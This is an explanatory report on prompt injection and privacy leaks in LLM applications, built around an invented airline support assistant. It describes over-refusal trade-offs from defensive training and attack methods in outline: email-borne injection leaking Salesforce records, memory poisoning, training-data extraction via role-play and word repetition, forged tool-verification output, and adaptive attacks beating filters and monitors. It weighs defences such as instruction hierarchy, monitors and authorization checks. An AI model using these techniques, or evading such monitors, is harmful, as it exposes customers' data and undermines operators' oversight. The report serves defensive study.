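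The attack was direct in the sense used here, because the attacker wrote to a support agent that was meant to answer incoming messages. Some accounts would call it indirect injection because the text arrived by email. Email made the loss larger because the agent could send long replies automatically. Zenity Labs estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time.

According to Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025), the replica was connected to a Salesforce test environment, so nobody lost real data. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering but expresses general suspicion of security researchers' reports, many of which it describes as overhyped. This finding has good outside support, because Microsoft reproduced the behaviour in March 2025, rated it critical,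 released a fix in April and paid Zenity 8,000 dollars.

The number of other agents at risk is much less certain. According to Mitchell, Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public agents remained wide open to similar attacks. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter from the team that presented the work, says only that they found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Finding an agent does not show that it is vulnerable or can reach customer data.

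Zenity Labs' tests suggest that Microsoft's fix mainly filters out messages that look like injections. Zenity Labs expects other wordings to get through, and the filter does not change what data the agent can access once an injection succeeds. The replica could fetch any customer's record to answer one customer's email. An operator could limit the loss much more reliably by restricting each session to one customer's records, or by having the tool return only the details the agent needs to forward a request.

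### Memory of earlier sessions

An application with memory stores details such as a birth date or a food allergy so that users don't have to repeat them, which keeps identity data available long after the task that required it. An attacker who prompts the model directly can obtain this data only if the application loads it into the attacker's own session. With a consumer chatbot, that normally requires access to the victim's account.

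A support assistant may make it easier for strangers to obtain identity data. Suppose the airline's assistant stores its notes under the passenger's name and loads them as soon as a user gives that name. The impostor could then ask what the passenger discussed last time and learn about a medical condition or a new address. The model would not need much persuasion, since customers often ask support staff to pick up where they left off. If the application loads notes only after the passenger logs in, the model has none to disclose to the impostor.

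An attacker without access to an account can try to reach the chatbot's memory through material that the account's owner asks it to read. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) demonstrated this on ChatGPT with a fictitious birthday. The owner asked for a summary of a web page that contained hidden instructions. The chatbot ended up requesting another page with the birthday in the web address, and the attacker's server recorded the request.

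This was indirect injection, and Yang and colleagues present the leak as a proof of concept. They measured how often the chatbot followed planted instructions, which is the first step, but not how often private data leaked. A new way of framing the instructions succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts, compared with 4 of 136 for an older one. The rate of leaks could be lower, since the later steps can fail too.

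Attackers can also write to an application's memory. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack that planted a false memory in ChatGPT, which then recommended malicious software when asked for code. Microsoft and OpenAI have since blocked the specific injections that Zenity used. Letting users see and delete what an application has saved would limit both kinds of harm.

In some attacks, the person typing is the victim. An attacker can publish a prompt that promises a useful result and wait for people to paste it into their chats, as in a case that the security company Check Point described in March 2026. The hostile text is then part of the user's own message, with no obvious sign that it should be distrusted. The attacker cannot read the reply, so the prompt has to get the data out another way, such as through a web request. If the application cannot contact unknown addresses, the data cannot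 be sent that way, even if the model follows the pasted prompt.

### Training data

A model can also memorize people's contact details from web pages, leaked documents and public archives in its training text. Getting the model to reproduce this data is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection, because the main obstacle is the developer's safety training and there may be no operator.

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023), Haoran Li and colleagues tried to get the model to disclose the email addresses of people in the Enron archive, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company. Direct requests almost always failed. The multi-step attack gave the model a role, added an invented reply in which the model accepted it, and then asked for the address, encouraging the model to guess if it was unsure. This recovered many addresses that were common in the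 archive but very few rare ones.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), describes an attack in which the researchers told ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly, with no attempt at persuasion. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes printed passages from its training data, which the researchers identified by matching them to a large collection of web text. Queries costing about 200 dollars produced more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained real people's contact details. Safety training had made the model less likely to print memorised text but had not removed that text from its parameters.

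Nasr and colleagues could not choose whose details their attack revealed, so it would be of little use to someone looking for a particular passenger. Haoran Li and colleagues could target a named person, but they succeeded mainly with people whose addresses the model had probably seen many times. A private person's address is harder to extract by either method if it appeared only once, on an obscure page.

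### Recall, web search or invention?

Chatbots that search the web can give out contact details without having memorised them. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The article covered work by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva on how people can use chatbots to find individuals' personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). A reporter who followed up the story found that ChatGPT gave out their own address and phone number, both out of date, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026).

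A chatbot that gives out a phone number may have recalled it from training, found it on a web page during the conversation, or invented it. The reply can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If the number came from a web page, the person it belongs to can ask the website to remove it. If it came from training, only the developer can act, by retraining the model or filtering its output. An invented number does not expose the person the user asked about, but it may belong to a stranger who starts getting calls.

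Researchers can separate the three by asking the same question with web search switched off and comparing the answer with the person's real details. A correct phone number in that test is strong evidence of recall, because seven digits after a known area code allow ten million combinations and a lucky guess is very unlikely. A correct work email address is much weaker evidence. Many Enron addresses, for example, were a first name, a full stop and a surname, so a model that had learned only the pattern could produce an address that was not in its training data.

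The outdated details in the Gizmodo case were once correct, so the model probably did not invent them. They could have come from old training data or from an old page found through a search. Gizmodo points out that telephone companies used to deliver books listing almost everyone's number and address to the whole city. In terms of contextual integrity, people's expectations about who may look up the same data have changed since then.

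Training data are the least useful of the four sources for the impostor at the airline. The model's developer never had the airline's booking database, and the parameters cannot contain details of a flight that someone booked last week. But if the airline fine-tuned a model on old support transcripts to improve its answers, the training text would include passengers' names, addresses and birth dates, and the model might memorise some of them. No login or tool permission could control who retrieved those details, because the model could produce them without using a tool.

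## Can a model be trained to resist, or an attack be detected?

A developer can train a model to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and an operator can add a detector, a separate program that looks for signs of an attack. Both measures have made attacks harder, but neither lets the airline's assistant verify a customer's identity.

### Ranking instructions by their source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attributed prompt injection to models often giving text from users and web pages the same priority as the operator's system prompt. Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, ranks the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then whatever the tools return. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot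 otherwise continue. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a user asks, but it should not agree to sell a car for one dollar.

The researchers taught this ranking with machine-generated examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. They then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For conflicting instructions, they used a model to generate system prompts with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages designed to get around them. The correct answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the hostile message, or another answer that obeyed the rule. If the hostile message left nothing else to answer, the model had to refuse.

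After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attempts to extract its system prompt 63% better than a version trained without the examples. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the examples included none, so the training apparently helped against kinds of attack it hadn't covered. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, without the training, was much less effective. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

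OpenAI's current ranking has four levels, with the company's own rules above the operator's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it in terms of the replies that each level allows. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

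Each level can narrow the set of replies allowed by the levels above it, but cannot widen it. If the airline's prompt forbids refunds for delays, replies that grant one are ruled out at the operator's level. None of the remaining replies can meet a customer's demand for that refund, so the model disregards the demand.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to apply this ranking through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. Each exercise had a rule that a short program could check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. An attacking model with its safety training removed tested messages on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, revised them and submitted the final version for the exercise. The attacks therefore became harder to resist as GPT-5 Mini improved. Across 16 tests, GPT-5 Mini's average resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a set of multi-turn conversations,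 the share of conflicts in which it obeyed the operator over the user rose from 83% to 95%.

The training still depends on which conflicts its designers think of. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained only conflicts involving a constraint on how to pursue a goal, and none between two goals. Adding conflicts between goals made two small open models follow the ranking better on tasks they had not seen in training.

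### How well do models keep to the ranking?

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. In the direct tests, a user's message conflicted with a rule in the system prompt. In the indirect tests, the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output. The table shows how often some of the models obeyed the higher-ranked instruction.

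| Model | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

An operator cannot infer one column from the other, as the results for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 show. For each test, the researchers ran one prepared user message five times without revising it, so the figures describe single attempts by an attacker who does not adapt. Developers have since released newer models.

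In the direct tests, models obeyed limits on the details of a tool call in 91.5% of conflicts, but obeyed a ban on using any tools in only 53.2%. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses to the system prompt telling the model to disregard attempts to override a rule, average compliance on comparable direct conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Goodside's similar warning had failed on GPT-3 in 2022, so newer models seem to follow such warnings better.

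People who can keep trying are a harder test. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after its training, and again with a monitor that checked its replies. Each worker tried to break ten combinations of a model and a type of rule. Workers who broke the same combination split a bounty, usually $510.

| Target | Average attempts per worker and rule | Share that ended in success |
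|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After the training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After the training, with the monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

These success rates are for one worker attacking one type of rule, but about 17 workers attacked most combinations. If each had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one of the 17 would succeed 88% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because some rules are harder to break than others. But an airline faces many attackers too, and the first to succeed can tell the rest, as people did on Telegram with the Instagram method.

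### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Other researchers have trained models for applications, like the program that screens résumés, in which only the developer gives instructions and everything else is data. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) put the instruction and the data in separate fields, divided by reserved markers, and used software to remove imitations of those markers from the data. They then trained a model on ordinary examples mixed with ones that had an extra instruction in the data, where the correct response was to ignore it.

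Handwritten attacks on the trained Llama model succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated attack that used the model's internal calculations succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues regard the instruction hierarchy, which appeared a few months later, as a more general version of their method. They report that OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini.

*SecAlign* (2024) also trains the model on the answer it should avoid. For each input x that contains an injection, the training set has a good answer y₊, which responds to the developer's instruction, and a bad answer y₋, which responds to the injected one. Training minimises

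−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The value falls when the model shifts probability from the bad answer to the good one. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%.

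*Meta-SecAlign* later found that SecAlign's method could make models much less useful. SecAlign's training examples had the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a model could learn to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment. Moving about half of the injections to the beginning of the data raised the model's success rate on legitimate tasks in an agent benchmark from 15.5% to 84.5%.

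StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow instructions in the instruction field and ignore any in the data field. This could protect the airline employee who asks a model to summarise a letter of complaint, but it does little for the support assistant. If the airline puts customers' messages in the instruction field, the impostor's instructions will be in the field the model is trained to follow. If it puts them in the data field, the assistant will ignore honest customers' requests too. *Meta-SecAlign* explicitly excludes malicious users from its scope.

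### A lie that breaks no ranking

The instruction hierarchy does cover users, but it only determines which instruction takes priority. In the invented airline conversation, the impostor never asked the assistant to break a rule. The system prompt allows the assistant to help a customer who has given a booking reference and a birth date, and the impostor led the assistant to accept a substitute for these details. In Guo and colleagues' notation, a reply that changes the address belongs to the operator's set Cᵢ if the customer has passed the check. A model that wrongly treats the check as passed will also treat the request and the rule as overlapping, so it can apply the ranking perfectly and still give away the account.

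Better training could prevent part of this. A more careful model could have noticed that the conversation didn't include the booking reference or birth date. Developers could add exercises in which a user claims to have passed a check and the model has to ask for the details anyway. Guo and colleagues tested similar training with forged system messages that gave the attacker authority, and it made GPT-5 Mini more resistant to such messages.

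However, training cannot give the model a fact it has no access to. A passenger who has really lost access to their mailbox could type the same six messages as the impostor. The model would compute the same probabilities for its replies to both, so it could not learn to refuse one and help the other.

### Filters on single messages

The detector that needs the least computing power is a filter that classifies each message as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it. The filter is usually a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. It can stop someone who pastes in a well-known jailbreak, but it works poorly against a gradual attack. The impostor's last message looked routine, and a filter that blocked it would also block real customers who had moved house.

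Attackers can also reword a message until the filter accepts it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some of them filters. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or on weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they revised in response to each defence.

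| Defence | Type | Who attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | Third party | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | Third party | Over 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording | User | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | User | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Third party | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Third party | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | Third party | Over 90% each |
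| PIGuard | Filter | Third party | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Third party | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden test | Third party | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The benchmark's standard, fixed attacks had succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 2% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of cases that allowed a comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, in all of them.

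Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be beaten at all, so they did not limit the attacker's computing power. Their figures therefore do not mean that nine out of ten hostile messages get through. One of their methods ran 32 separate sessions of five rounds for each case and retrained the attacking model along the way. The automated attacks on filters could also see the filter's confidence score. The impostor at the airline's chat window has none of these advantages, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

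Only two of the defences were tested against an attacking user, and both tests involved jailbreaks, so the study did not directly measure how well the defences would protect an application like the airline's. But a user who writes whole messages and reads the replies has at least as much freedom as someone who plants text in a web page, so there is little reason to expect these defences to do better in a chat window. If a defence has been tested against only a fixed list of attacks, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that it works.

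### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A detector that has access to the full conversation can detect problems that no single message reveals. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the monitor was a second copy of the trained GPT-5 Mini. It received the ranking of instructions, the entire conversation and the latest reply, and rated from 1 to 5 how well that reply followed the ranking.

The monitor reduced the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. The researchers also trained a model specifically to attack the defended model. Its success rate started low and rose throughout training, but it rose much more slowly when the monitor was in place. Against fixed attacks, which the trained model already resisted well, extra safeguards of this kind added little and made the system less capable. The researchers counted an attack as failed whenever the monitor flagged the reply, but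 in the trial with human attackers they did not measure how often the monitor would flag replies to honest users.

A monitor for the airline would work better if it checked the assistant's conduct rather than the customer's intentions. In the fourth turn of the invented conversation, the assistant confirmed details of a booking although nobody had given a reference or a birth date. A monitor given the system prompt and the full conversation could catch this breach without determining whether the customer was lying. A monitor given only the last exchange would probably miss it, because by then the assistant had written that it had confirmed the customer's identity.

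The monitor may also make the same mistake as the assistant, because both read the same persuasive conversation and, in Guo and colleagues' tests, both were the same model. A different model might be less likely to repeat the mistake, but it would add cost and could still accept the false premise.

### Monitors of internal activations

Wang and colleagues built their detector, which they call DART, to follow a model's activations through a conversation. It uses the direction described earlier, from which they had removed the shifts that ordinary conversations produce. After each new message or tool result, it computes

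Aₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u

where h₀ is the model's activations after the system prompt alone, hₜ₊₁ is its activations after the latest text, and u is the direction associated with harm. Aₜ measures how far the conversation has moved along that direction, so several small steps can cross a threshold that none would cross alone. The researchers set the threshold at the level that 90% of harmless sample conversations stayed below. When a conversation crosses it, the software adds a reminder that quotes the text responsible for the largest step and tells the model not to go along with it.

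DART was tested on six open models. MT-AgentRisk is the closer match to direct injection because the user splits a harmful task into separate requests that each look acceptable. In ASEval, the hostile instructions arrive through tool results.

| Result | MT-AgentRisk (user attacks) | ASEval (planted instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 100% | 60% to 85%, depending on the model |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 12% on average, up to 28% | 0% |
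| Attack success without and with DART | 84% and 25% | 97% and 52% |
| Harmless conversations answered without and with DART | 93% and 85% | 97% and 97% |

Each benchmark included only 40 harmful and 40 harmless conversations per model. Zero false alarms in 40 harmless conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 7%.

On MT-AgentRisk, DART flagged every attack, but a quarter still succeeded because the model carried on despite the reminder. Qwen3-32B did so in 53% of cases. In a separate test with planted instructions, the reminder raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on the small Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues explain that the reminder quoted the hostile instruction and the model then followed it. Ending the conversation was more reliable. In a smaller MT-AgentRisk test, it stopped every attack on all six models, using a stricter threshold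 that no harmless sample conversation had crossed.

DART may also miss kinds of attack that differ from those used to build it. An earlier version, without the correction for ordinary shifts, flagged an average of 84% of successful ActorBreaker attacks, but only 14% on one of the six models. Husieva and Alvarez similarly found that a direction learned from one attack method generally worked best on that method, and that transfer was weakest when X-Teaming was involved.

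A control experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that their direction mainly detects instructions that look out of place, and responds less to harm. They kept the wrapper of an injection attack but replaced its goal with a harmless one, and the monitor still flagged 98% of the texts. In a benchmark with no injected text, where the danger lay in the agent's own choice of action, the method separated unsafe from safe behaviour with an AUROC of at most 0.71 on the more capable models.

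This is a problem for the airline because a request to change an address looks ordinary. If the real passenger and the impostor type the same messages and get the same replies, the model's activations are the same too, and no threshold can separate them. An airline that rents its model from a developer may also have no access to the activations. Wang and colleagues do not report testing DART against attackers who adapt to the monitor, the kind of attackers who beat the 12 earlier defences.

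### The cost to honest customers

A defence's success rate means little unless we also know how often it refuses honest users. Wallace and colleagues found that their training left most harmless requests unaffected, but it made the model more likely to refuse innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless messages that resembled jailbreaks. They had designed the tests for these two kinds of message to provoke wrongful refusals, and they expected little effect in ordinary use.

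Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly. Their training set included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model failed the exercise if it refused them. When they left these requests out, average resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who looked only at resistance would have chosen the worse model. Even with the full training set, the share of ordinary chats in which judges preferred the model to OpenAI's older o1 fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

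A detector's false alarms can far outnumber its real ones because attacks are rare. Suppose the airline has 50,000 chats a month and 50 of them are attacks. A monitor that catches every attack but also flags 12% of harmless chats, as DART did on average in MT-AgentRisk, would raise about 6,000 false alarms a month. Fewer than one flagged chat in a hundred would be an attack. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about one harmless chat in a thousand. The airline's false-alarm rate might be lower than 12%, because the harmless conversations in that benchmark used the same tools as the attacks, while many airline customers only want to know whether their flight is on time.

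A detector's false alarms are also unlikely to fall on customers at random. Someone who has lost their phone, can't open their mailbox and needs to change an address before tomorrow's flight sounds much like an impostor. If the airline responds to an alarm with a login page or an employee instead of a refusal, a false alarm only delays an honest customer, so the airline can use a more sensitive detector.

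## Can an application be built so that a persuaded model does no harm?

A login page can establish who is typing, which neither training nor a detector could do for the airline. The wider design principle is that ordinary software settles who the customer is and what they may do, using facts that the conversation cannot change. The decision on each tool call then has the form

decision = f(a, i, R)

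where a is the call the model has requested, i is the identity that the software has verified, and R is the airline's own records. The conversation H is not an input. An impostor can still persuade the model to request a harmful call, but can obtain only what f allows for a person with that verified identity.

David C suggests judging the danger by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The same post cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges while processing someone's text than that person has. Under this rule, a stranger using the airline's chat window could do only what they can do on its website.

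Operators usually break this rule by giving a model tools that its task does not need, giving the tools too many permissions, or letting high-impact actions run without independent approval, according to OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025). Excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### Authentication before the chat

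The airline can require passengers to log in before they discuss a booking. The login page checks a password, and perhaps a code from the passenger's phone, and a story about a lost mailbox has no effect on that check. The software then attaches the passenger's account number to the session, outside the text that the model reads and writes. People who have not logged in can still ask about baggage rules or whether a flight is on time.

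Passengers who booked through a travel agency and have no account can enter their booking reference and birth date in a form, and software can compare both with the record. The system prompt already requires these details, but the model does the comparison.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CRAFT, the simulated customer who knows the company's policy, also tested what happens when a model is responsible for authentication. The researchers gave a retail agent a short, clear rule to authenticate customers before sensitive actions, along with a tool for doing so. Attackers still got the agent to act without authentication in 6.7% of runs with GPT-4o and 46.7% with a Qwen model, though both models are old.

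*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a support chatbot either ask for credentials when the model tries to act or block access to other customers' data for the whole session. The first option spares most customers a login. However, customers have to enter their credentials in a form that software checks, because a model that reads them in the chat can be persuaded to accept something else instead.

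A login does not stop a thief who has the password. It also shuts out passengers who have lost theirs, and the account recovery they need becomes the obvious target for attackers, as it was at Instagram.

### Limited records and narrow tools

In the earlier version, the assistant could find any booking by name and flight. In a safer version, the lookup tool has no field for a passenger's name. The software fills in the account number from the login, so the model can only choose among the logged-in customer's bookings. The impostor's fourth message, which asked the assistant to match the route and date, would then fail because the assistant has no call that opens the passenger's record.

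Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to a booking assistant. A user who claims to be planning a surprise party asks it whether a friend has any reservations that week. If the assistant has only that user's access rights, it cannot look up the friend's reservations, and the researchers expect the restriction not to make it less useful.

Companies do not always build their assistants this way. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports on a month of test attacks against two assistants that a company was already using in the workplace chat service Slack. The assistants acted through service accounts that had more rights than the employee making the request. In threads with several participants, one assistant leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data.

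Tools also need narrow inputs. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool that takes a recipient and an amount. A rule that merely allows the model to use this tool is too coarse, because the model can still choose any recipient. The airline's refund tool should have no recipient field and always refund the card used to buy the ticket.

For an address change, the safest tool may be one that only returns a link to the settings page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that translates each request into one of a few fixed actions, such as referring a user to the settings page to change a password. The airline's assistant could do the same with addresses. The impostor could persuade it to send the link, but would still have to log in to change the address.

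The lookup tool should also return fewer fields. The assistant needs flight times and refund status, but rarely a birth date. If it has to check a birth date, the tool can return just a yes or no. The software then has to limit wrong guesses per booking, because a limit per chat would reset whenever the impostor opened a new one. If the impostor knows the birth year, five guesses give about a 1.4% chance of finding the right date.

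### An authorization check on every call

Tool calls that remain possible must still pass an authorization check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines this check as a function that takes a tool call, a record of the agent's identity and limits, and a set of rules, and returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate". The function must not involve a model, and the same inputs must always give the same answer. If the rules are unavailable or the agent's record has expired, it returns "deny". The platform must also prevent tool calls from bypassing the check.

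Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, specify how several rules combine. Their software allows a call only if

(at least one permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (the evaluation produced no error)

where ∧ means "and". For a change of address, the permit might cover logged-in passengers changing their own details. A requirement might be the owner's confirmation, and a prohibition might cover accounts that the airline has frozen. If the database fails to answer, the last condition rejects the call, so missing evidence never counts as permission.

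The rules can also refer to earlier events. LEANGUARD records each approved call before sending it to the tool. If a refund request times out, the airline does not yet know whether the money went out, but the record prevents the assistant from paying twice.

Sankar and colleagues tested the system with five Qwen models. On simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks with ordinary customers, agents carried out at least 33 calls that broke the rules without the check, and none with it. When rejections came with an explanation, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the check, a difference that was not statistically significant.

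On DTap, the benchmark behind the telecom tests described earlier, the check reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom results are a better guide because honest customers rarely needed changes. In those tests, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

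The check needs to control every route to a harmful action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes that a check's position determines which operations it can inspect and which effects it can block. If the airline checks refunds but also gives the assistant a general tool for running database commands, the impostor can try to get a refund or a new address through that tool.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On simulated airline tasks, the checking software in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) handled about 24,000 decisions a second.

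### APort Vault: the same attacks with and without a check

*APort Vault* (Uchi Uchibeke, September 2026) isolates the effect of the authorization check. Uchibeke ran a public contest, with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to get a payment agent at a simulated bank to send money to recipients its policy did not allow. The contest yielded 4,371 usable attacks from 1,128 sessions, nearly all in one week of March 2026.

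Uchibeke replayed these attacks on 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one condition, the bank's software carried out any transfer the model requested. In the other, the software first checked the transfer against the bank's policy. One series of runs used only the attacker's last message, and another used the full sequence.

The contest had five levels with different policies. Levels 2 to 4 allowed payments to some recipients and forbade the rest, so they are the best test of the check. Level 2 had three approved recipients and a limit of $2,500. Levels 3 and 4 each had one approved recipient and a lower limit, and Level 4 also required an audit code. The table combines the three levels.

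| Result at Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs in which a payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs in which a forbidden recipient was paid | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some combinations of model and condition were incomplete. In the 68,970 cases run both with and without the check, using the same model and messages, there were 105 forbidden payments without it and none with it. The check still allowed almost all transfers, rejecting only 187 of the 25,640 it evaluated, 148 of them because of the recipient.

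A count of zero still leaves some uncertainty, especially because the runs reuse attacks from only 790 sessions, and one person's attacks tend to be similar. If each session independently had a probability p of beating the check, the chance of no success in 790 sessions would be (1 − p)⁷⁹⁰. This is about 5% when p is 0.38%, the upper bound Uchibeke gives. With the model alone, attacks from 24 of the 790 sessions, or 3%, led to at least one forbidden payment.

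One session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, and ten sessions produced 90% of them. The average failure rate of 0.18% is therefore a poor measure of the danger from a skilled attacker. Attacks also transferred poorly between models, with none working on more than five of the 14. Five models made no forbidden payments.

Level 5 allowed no payments, but its prompt told the model to call the transfer tool anyway. Without the check, payments went through in 5,362 of 22,320 runs. With the check, the software rejected all 9,385 transfers the models requested.

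### Forged verification records

Most of the successful multi-turn attacks used a forged record. In 103 attempts from eight sessions, all at Level 2, the attacker typed fake output from the bank's recipient-verification tool, showing that the recipient had passed.

When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations with the model alone, these attempts led to 111 forbidden payments in 1,441 runs. All other multi-turn attacks at the three levels led to 19 forbidden payments. Seven models made forbidden payments, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the Claude and Gemini models made none. Sending only the last message led to one forbidden payment in 532 runs.

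The attackers forged a statement that the bank had already checked the recipient, so they did not have to argue that the bank should break its rule. The forgery probably worked through the role confusion that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured, because it imitated the style of a tool result. With the authorization check in place, the same attempts led to no forbidden payments in 1,234 runs, because the software looked up the recipient on its own list and never read the transcript.

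An impostor could similarly paste a message into the chat that looks like output from the airline's identity check. If only the login page can mark a session as verified, the fake message may change what the assistant writes but not which account its tools can open.

### What the benchmark leaves open

APort Vault covers one tool in one simulated bank. The zero result is less surprising than it looks, because software that compares a recipient with a short list should be right every time. The test shows that the check worked as designed and that payments continued with it in place. The replayed messages were fixed in advance, so no attacker could respond to a rejection by searching for a gap in the rules.

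Uchibeke did not test honest customers, so the benchmark does not measure how often the check would block a legitimate payment. The policy also applied to the bank's agent and was the same for every contestant. The results therefore concern where an agent may send money, and do not show whether software can tell a passenger from an impostor.

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. This is less of a concern because the main result depends on recorded transfers rather than anyone's judgement, and the analysis script and most of the data are public.

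### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Another approach protects the sequence of actions from text the model reads along the way. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models: a privileged model that has tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them under variable names, so the privileged model can use a result without reading it.

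Suppose an airline employee asks an assistant to send a passenger the form requested in their complaint letter. The privileged model plans the steps: get the letter, extract the form's name and the passenger's e-mail address, get the form, and send it. The quarantined model extracts the name and address. A hidden instruction in the letter cannot add a refund to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the letter.

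The instruction could still make the quarantined model extract the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the form there. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, addresses this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels before each tool call. An address taken from the letter counts as untrusted, so the software can stop the e-mail or ask the employee to approve it.

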